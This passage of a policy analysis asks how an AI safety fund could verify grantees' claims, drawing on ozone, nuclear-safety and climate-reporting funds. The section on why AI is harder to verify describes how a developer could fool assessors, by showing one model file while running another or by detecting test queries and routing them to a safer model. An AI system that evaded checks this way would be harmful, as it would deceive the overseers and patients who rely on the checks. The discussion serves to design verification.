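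The earlier limit of nine dangerous answers in 300 risks false accusations, because an honest start-up whose chatbot has a true rate of 3 per cent will often exceed it by chance. If the fund instead treated 20 or more dangerous answers as evidence of a lie, it would wrongly accuse about one such start-up in 1,000. It would still catch nearly every start-up that reported 3 per cent when the true rate was 12, but it would almost always miss one that had rounded down from 4.

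Small grants give a fund little leverage. Withholding the 2,000 euros budgeted for the chatbot's repairs, as suggested earlier, is a weak deterrent on its own because the start-up would save about as much by faking the repairs. For this to deter it, the fund would have to be certain of catching it, and re-testing every repair costs 1,125 euros, more than half the repair budget.

Many developers would test honestly without any of this, because they don't want to hurt anyone. The calculation concerns the others, and a fund can't tell from an application which kind of developer submitted it.

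### Three funds compared

Three existing funds check in very different ways whether recipients keep their promises. The Multilateral Fund is the ozone-protection fund mentioned earlier. The Nuclear Safety Account, at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), paid to make Soviet-designed reactors safer. The Capacity-building Initiative for Transparency helps developing countries report on their greenhouse gas emissions and climate policies.

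| Fund | Who can check the recipient's claims | What a recipient risks by breaking its promises |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | Verifiers, normally before each later tranche | Later tranches, public criticism and its standing under a treaty with trade restrictions |
| Nuclear Safety Account | International inspectors, with the government's cooperation | Little at first, and later its prospects of joining the EU |
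| Capacity-building Initiative for Transparency | Expert reviewers, who need consent to visit | No penalty from the reviewers |

### The Multilateral Fund

The Multilateral Fund works alongside a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) explains that every member must report its data on ozone-destroying chemicals each year. A committee of ten countries oversees compliance and names those that fall short, though a country can report its own failure and ask for more time or help. The treaty also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that cheats risks more than its next payment from the Fund.

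The Multilateral Fund's *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee* offered China $270 million for 2011 to 2015. In return, China promised to limit its use of HCFCs, and to cut that use by 10 per cent in 2015. HCFCs are a group of chemicals found in refrigerators and insulating foam. Before receiving each tranche, China had to show that it had met the limits for all the relevant years and, unless the fund's committee waived the requirement, that an independent party had verified this. From 2012 it also had to confirm that it had an enforceable system of import licences and quotas.

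For factories, the agreement required a random check of at least 5 per cent of the production lines converted to other chemicals that year. If 100 lines were reported as converted and ten of those reports were false, a sample of five would include at least one fake about 42 per cent of the time. But the manager of a single fake line would face only a 5 per cent chance of a check. By the formula above, that manager would have to stand to lose 20 times the saving from cheating before honesty became the better choice. The sample therefore deterred the government, which could lose the next tranche because of one bad line, more than it deterred any individual factory.

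The verifiers also had other interests. The World Bank checked China's total consumption while managing a $73 million part of the same programme, for which it was due $5.3 million in support costs. It therefore had a reason to want the tranches to continue.

The payment schedule also weakened the fund's leverage, because 59 per cent of the money was due in 2011 and 2012, before the first numerical limit applied. The last tranche was due for approval at the final meeting of 2015, before full-year figures for 2015 could be available, so the fund's leverage over that year's target had to come from the treaty and the next stage of funding. For a later stage of these programmes, UNEP describes a rule that holds back at least 10 per cent of the refrigeration-servicing money until the last tranche. In the $50,000 example, a final tranche of 10 per cent would reach $100,000 only on a grant of $1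 million.

Even this combination of checks missed serious cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that atmospheric measurements showed a rise in emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned since 2010. The Stimson Center recounts that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced the emissions to illegal production and use in China, and that the government then acted against some of the violators. Random checks on converted factories could hardly have found producers who were hiding from the authorities.

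Reported figures still need outside scrutiny. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) says that developing countries are ahead of their required HCFC cuts, but notes that their HCFC production has exceeded their consumption every year since 2014. Exports could explain the gap, so it warrants investigation but doesn't prove cheating.

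The ozone layer is expected to recover by the middle of the century. The Multilateral Fund's checks are only part of the reason, because trade restrictions, substitute chemicals and the small number of manufacturers also helped. The fund's size matters too. Its members set the budget every three years after a panel estimates what poorer countries need, and it has $965 million for 2024 to 2026. An AI fund could copy the random checks and the verification before each tranche, but it would lack a supporting treaty and have no equivalent to atmospheric measurements.

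### The Nuclear Safety Account

The EBRD set up the Nuclear Safety Account in 1993 at the G7's request, according to *EBRD nuclear safety work gets boost from European Union* (Sconosciuto). *The Limits of Conditionality* (Van Oudenaren, 2001) explains that Western experts considered the oldest Soviet-designed reactors too flawed to bring up to modern standards. The strategy was for donors to pay for quick, fairly cheap improvements and for governments to close those reactors as soon as they could.

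| Country | What it promised or received | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | Safety upgrades for four reactors at Kozloduy | The operator installed them, and safety improved |
| Bulgaria | Closure of two reactors by the end of 1997 and two more by the end of 1998 | Bulgaria closed them around 2003 and in 2006 |
| Lithuania | A safety assessment of the Ignalina plant | Assessors completed it, and the reactors closed in 2004 and 2009 |
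| Russia | Safety conditions on funding it accepted in 1993 | Russia soon broke them |
| Ukraine | Closure of Chernobyl | The last reactor shut down at the end of 2000 |

Bulgaria is the clearest case of a fund getting the work it paid for but not the result it wanted. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited Kozloduy in 1990 and 1991. They found poor working practices and incomplete operating procedures, and told the government it was imprudent to keep the reactors running. In June 1993 Bulgaria accepted 24 million ECU (the euro's predecessor) for fire protection, better control rooms and an emergency water system, and agreed to the closure dates.

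The upgrades made closure less attractive. The plant's state-owned operator paid 57.8 million ECU of the programme's 125.1 million ECU cost and, having spent that much, was reluctant to shut the reactors within a few years. The plant also supplied 45.5 per cent of the country's electricity in 1994. A new government took office after the December 1994 elections, and by mid-1995 officials claimed that two of the reactors could run until 2004 and the other two until at least 2010.

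That October, Western governments asked Bulgaria not to restart the oldest reactor until further tests showed that its steel pressure vessel was sound. Bulgarian officials replied that their own institutes and the Russian designer had already tested it thoroughly. Van Oudenaren quotes a commentator who called the 1993 agreement "an act of national nihilism". The donors had inspectors' reports but no authority to shut the reactor down.

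Bulgaria closed the reactors when a larger incentive, EU membership, was at stake. From 1998, the EU demanded that countries wanting to join take specific steps towards closure on agreed timetables. Bulgaria, Slovakia and Lithuania committed to shutting eight reactors early, and the EU promised to help pay for dismantling them, according to the European Commission. Novinite links the closures at Kozloduy to the membership negotiations. The EBRD set up a separate fund for Kozloduy in 2001. By the end of 2023 it had received more than 1.2 billion euros, about 50 times the original grant without adjusting for inflation.

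Nuclear Engineering International's *EBRD looks at a new agenda in Ukraine* adds that the later funds helped to replace the lost electricity. Without that help, recipients would have had to find new power stations at home to keep the promise. Recipients could also bargain over this money. According to RFE/RL, some Lithuanian parties tried to reopen the closure agreement because they first wanted guaranteed funding for the whole process.

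The EBRD says that the Nuclear Safety Account funded one of several safety assessments of the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania, and that regulators found design flaws nobody could fully resolve. A good assessment gave Lithuania and the EU better information, but Lithuania's EU membership agreement set the closure dates.

Ukraine kept its promise for similar reasons. It was not a candidate for EU membership but wanted good relations with the West. *Funds to shut Chernobyl* (Financial Times, 1998) reported that in 1998 the EBRD moved $15 million from short-term upgrades at Chernobyl's third reactor to dismantling the whole plant. The grant therefore no longer helped to keep the reactor running. The bank also made a $215 million loan for replacement reactors conditional on confirmation that Chernobyl had closed for good, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Russia had much less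 reason to comply, because the aid on offer was tiny compared with its nuclear industry's needs.

Van Oudenaren still considers the policy partly successful, since the upgrades may have helped prevent another disaster like Chernobyl, though nobody can prove it. The case is a warning against paying to repair an AI system that ought to be withdrawn. If an assessment finds that a child-welfare model is unsuitable, a grant to improve its accuracy gives the ministry another reason to keep it. The fund would do better to help pay for the caseworkers who would replace it. The health chatbot would be easier to withdraw than a reactor that supplies half a country's electricity.

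### The Capacity-building Initiative for Transparency

Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own climate targets and report on their progress every two years. The Capacity-Building Initiative for Transparency, managed by the Global Environment Facility (GEF), pays for the staff training and data systems that developing countries need to do this. Fourteen donors provided the first $61.6 million and paid everything they had pledged, according to the GEF's *Progress Report on the Capacity-Building Initiative for Transparency* (2024). The GEF has since financed the initiative from its regular funds.

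Outside experts review the reports, but the rules of the UN's climate treaty body, the UNFCCC, limit what they can do. The experts check whether a report follows the rules, consider whether the country is meeting its target, and suggest improvements. They may not judge whether the target or the country's policies are adequate. They can visit only with the government's consent, and the rules describe the process as "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". A country could therefore set an easy target, report honestly that it had met it, and get a good review.

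Many countries have taken part despite these limits, and perhaps partly because of them. By November 2025 the initiative had supported 109 projects in 101 countries at a cost of $195.3 million, according to the *Report by the Global Environment Facility* (2025). The countries it supported in early 2024, including China and India, produced 82.9 per cent of emissions from the agreement's developing countries.

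There is less evidence on how good the reporting became. In the projects' own progress reports, 83.3 per cent were rated moderately satisfactory or better for their objectives, but those ratings do not measure whether a country's emissions figures are accurate. Money also moved slowly. By March 2024 projects had spent 36.6 per cent of their funding, and those approved in the 2021 financial year had waited an average of 15 months for their first payment.

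C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), a paper on revising the reporting rules, calls countries' use of the rules in their first reports a technical success. The second reports are due in December 2026. If reviewers found fewer errors in these, and the improvement was greater in countries with completed projects than in similar countries without them, that would be reasonable evidence that the grants improved reporting, but it would not show whether they reduced emissions.

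An AI fund could follow this model by paying developers to write better safety reports without judging whether their systems are safe enough. However, a climate expert can check a country's reported emissions against its fuel imports, while a hospital has no similar figure to check the chatbot's report against.

### Why AI is harder to verify

A start-up can change its chatbot in minutes by switching base models, training it further or editing the hidden instructions that tell it how to behave, which is easier than for a factory that has replaced its machinery to go back to the old chemicals. Even if the assessor tested the right chatbot on Monday, patients may be using a different one by Friday.

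Developers can make such changes easier to detect with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. The start-up would give the assessor the hashes of the model and its instructions, and the fund could later check whether they still match. But a dishonest start-up could show the fund one file and run another. If it rents access to a closed model from a large provider, it may not have the model file, and the provider could update the model without telling anyone.

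The start-up could also recognise the test. If all the questions come from one account and follow the same format, it could send them to a safer, more expensive model. Nurses who use ordinary phones and write like patients would be harder to spot.

Chatbots are in one respect easier to inspect than reactors, because anyone can question a public chatbot without visiting its developer. But when a ministry uses a system internally to score children, outsiders need records to find out what the system did and what happened afterwards. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for governing AI, notes a wider concern that research on the effects of digital technologies often faces restrictions on data.

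Results also depend on how people use a system. The chatbot might answer a neatly written question about a fever safely but miss the danger when a worried parent mentions the same symptoms over six messages. A developer that fails a re-test can therefore say the questions were unfair, and it will sometimes be right. The fund needs to decide in advance how many questions it will ask, in which languages and formats, and how graders will resolve disagreements, while keeping the questions secret.

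Much of the current work on verifying international AI agreements concerns the training of frontier models. Many proposals would track the large numbers of specialised processors that such training needs, which are expensive and fairly hard to hide. Tracking processors is of little use here, because the start-up in the earlier budget spends 500 euros on computing, and that bill would not show whether its chatbot gives the right dose. Proposals to confirm which model a computer is running are more relevant, but they would not show that the model is safe for patients.

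### What a fund can use instead

A fund without legal powers can get some verification power by contract. The Multilateral Fund's agreement with China requires the country to provide the information needed to check its compliance. A grant agreement with the start-up could likewise let an assessor use the live chatbot, compare it with a stored copy and read the nurses' original grades for two years after the last payment. The start-up would have agreed to these checks in advance, so refusing one would break its contract.

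But a contract is useful only if the fund will enforce it, and few funds would sue a company with five employees in another country over 20,000 euros. The fund would have more leverage if it kept part of the grant until after a re-test, say six months after release. This would be harder on a start-up, which has wages to pay in the meantime. If a developer had to borrow $100,000 at 15 per cent a year for those six months, it would pay $7,500 in interest, which the fund should cover. A contract also binds only those who sign it, so it would give the fund no access to a closed base model unless the model's provider agreed.

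Random re-tests, like the back-checks in Gujarat, make detection cheaper. In the $50,000 example, a one-in-five chance of a re-test that always exposes a sham is enough to deter one if the developer has $250,000 at stake. A start-up that cheats on five successive updates, each with a one-in-five chance of such a re-test, has a 67 per cent chance of being caught at least once. The fund would have to keep the right to re-test after the grant ended and set aside money to do so.

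Publishing the results lets people with no connection to the fund look for mistakes. A rival developer could repeat the tests, and a doctor could notice that the reported answers look too good. Publication also gives developers more to lose by cheating, because hospitals would hear about it. The fund should publish only half the questions and keep the rest for re-tests, so developers cannot train their chatbots on all of them.

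The people who did the work are often the best witnesses. In the example, the nurses know that they marked 12 per cent of the answers as dangerous. They could send their grades to the fund and the start-up at the same time, which would cost almost nothing and make it much harder to change the figures later. This would not help if the start-up had given the nurses a specially prepared version to test.

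A confidential complaints channel would cover problems that the grades don't show. But if only two nurses worked on the project, the start-up would quickly guess which one had complained. The fund could offer her work on another assessment, though it could not protect her in a small town where the start-up's founder also runs the clinic.

Regulators and buyers can impose consequences that a fund cannot. A medical regulator may be able to order the chatbot offline, and a hospital can cancel its contract. But a fund that relies on them has to know whether they are doing their job. Before lending to Ukraine, the EBRD received a report from international regulators confirming that Ukraine's nuclear regulator was independent and well resourced. Years later, in connection with another EBRD loan, Bankwatch's *Ukraine Nuclear Safety Upgrade Programme* (2016) accused the regulator of lacking independence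 and said it had extended a reactor's life although the operator had not finished the most important safety upgrades.

Bankwatch campaigns against keeping these reactors open, so its account needs checking. Its earlier briefing, *EBRD money and nuclear safety in Ukraine* (2015), also says the EBRD had claimed that the loan gave it important leverage, and argues that events showed this was too optimistic. A regulator confirmed as independent before the first payment may not stay independent.

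A fund would struggle to confirm that a start-up had withdrawn a chatbot, because the start-up could put it back online under another name the next day. The fund would have to ask clinics whether patients had stopped using it. Even the closure of a nuclear reactor can be hard to confirm. According to EUbusiness, EU auditors found that governments described their old plants as irreversibly closed before completing all the steps the European Commission uses to judge this.

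Combining these measures makes a sham more likely to be exposed. If re-tests have a 20 per cent chance of exposing it, and nurses or outside readers have an independent 15 per cent chance, the combined chance is 32 per cent. Honesty is then more profitable for the developer once about $156,000 is at stake, instead of $250,000. For most small developers, that is still more than a fund could threaten to withhold, so the deterrent would depend mainly on whether hospitals cared about the findings.

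### Developers who never apply

None of these measures gives a fund power over a developer that has never taken its money. Suppose a region has 100 health chatbots and the fund supports 20 of them. It could check those 20 perfectly and still have no power over the other 80, which might include the most dangerous.

The fund could still pay nurses to test public chatbots without asking the developers, as long as local law and the services' terms allow it. Testing the other 80 would cost 90,000 euros, at 1,125 euros each. Hospitals and patients would then know which ones to avoid, but the tests would not force developers to fix any faults. That would take a government, as it did in the CFC-11 case after outsiders found the violation.

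A fund also cannot examine systems that governments keep secret, such as those used by police or intelligence agencies, unless the government cooperates. It cannot recall a dangerous open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

### The case for leaving inspection out

Some funds would do better not to inspect at all. The main advantage is that governments are more willing to join when nobody will judge or punish them, as climate reporting shows. A ministry might welcome money to test its welfare system but refuse it if the results could end up in a foreign audit.

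Developers may also be more open with an assessor who is only there to help, as they were in the GIZ assessments. If a fault could cost the start-up its next tranche of funding, its engineers would have a reason to hide it from the assessor, who might otherwise have helped fix it.

Suppose 100 developers each have a chatbot with one serious fault. If the fund inspects, 40 developers apply and 80 per cent of them fix the fault, which makes 32 repairs. If it only assists, all 100 apply and 40 per cent fix the fault, which makes 40 repairs. These figures are invented, and if only 30 per cent of the assisted developers fixed the fault, assistance would lead to 30 repairs, fewer than inspection. A fund could find the real figures by offering the two kinds of grant in similar places and paying for an anonymous survey of repairs.

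Governments take sovereignty seriously, and a foreign inspector with the right to enter a ministry would remind many of them of Bulgaria's quarrel with its donors. Choosing assessors from the country or region would remove part of the objection, but it would not satisfy a government that opposes any outside scrutiny.

Cost is a weaker argument, at least for chatbots. Re-testing 20 of 100 grantees would cost 22,500 euros, slightly less than one more full safety budget. Inspecting a government system costs much more, because assessors have to negotiate access, protect personal records and often work on the ministry's premises.

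Leaving inspection out makes most sense when the developer is the main user of the findings, or when the fund can directly judge the work it is paying for. A university group that wants to know where its farming tool fails has no reason to falsify the results. A fund buying 600 test questions in Kiswahili can have a native speaker read them before it pays. Omitting inspection also makes sense where a capable regulator already has the right to inspect, since a second inspector would mostly add paperwork.

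A fund that only assists is the wrong choice when a hospital will rely on the report to choose a product, or when people cannot avoid the system. In those cases, a false report can do more harm than no report, because people trust it when they would otherwise have been cautious. The fund should therefore never issue a certificate, and each report it pays for should state that nobody has verified the results.

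One fund could both help developers and verify their systems if it kept the two jobs separate. *International AI Institutions* treats enforcing standards and distributing benefits as different models, but raises the possibility of combining functions in one body, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. An AI fund could offer confidential help to any developer and verified assessments to those that want to show hospitals a result. Different staff would run each service, and the helpers would not share their findings with the verifiers. The initial contract would need one exception to confidentiality. If a helper found a fault that could kill a patient and the start-up kept the chatbot online, the fund would warn the clinics that used it.
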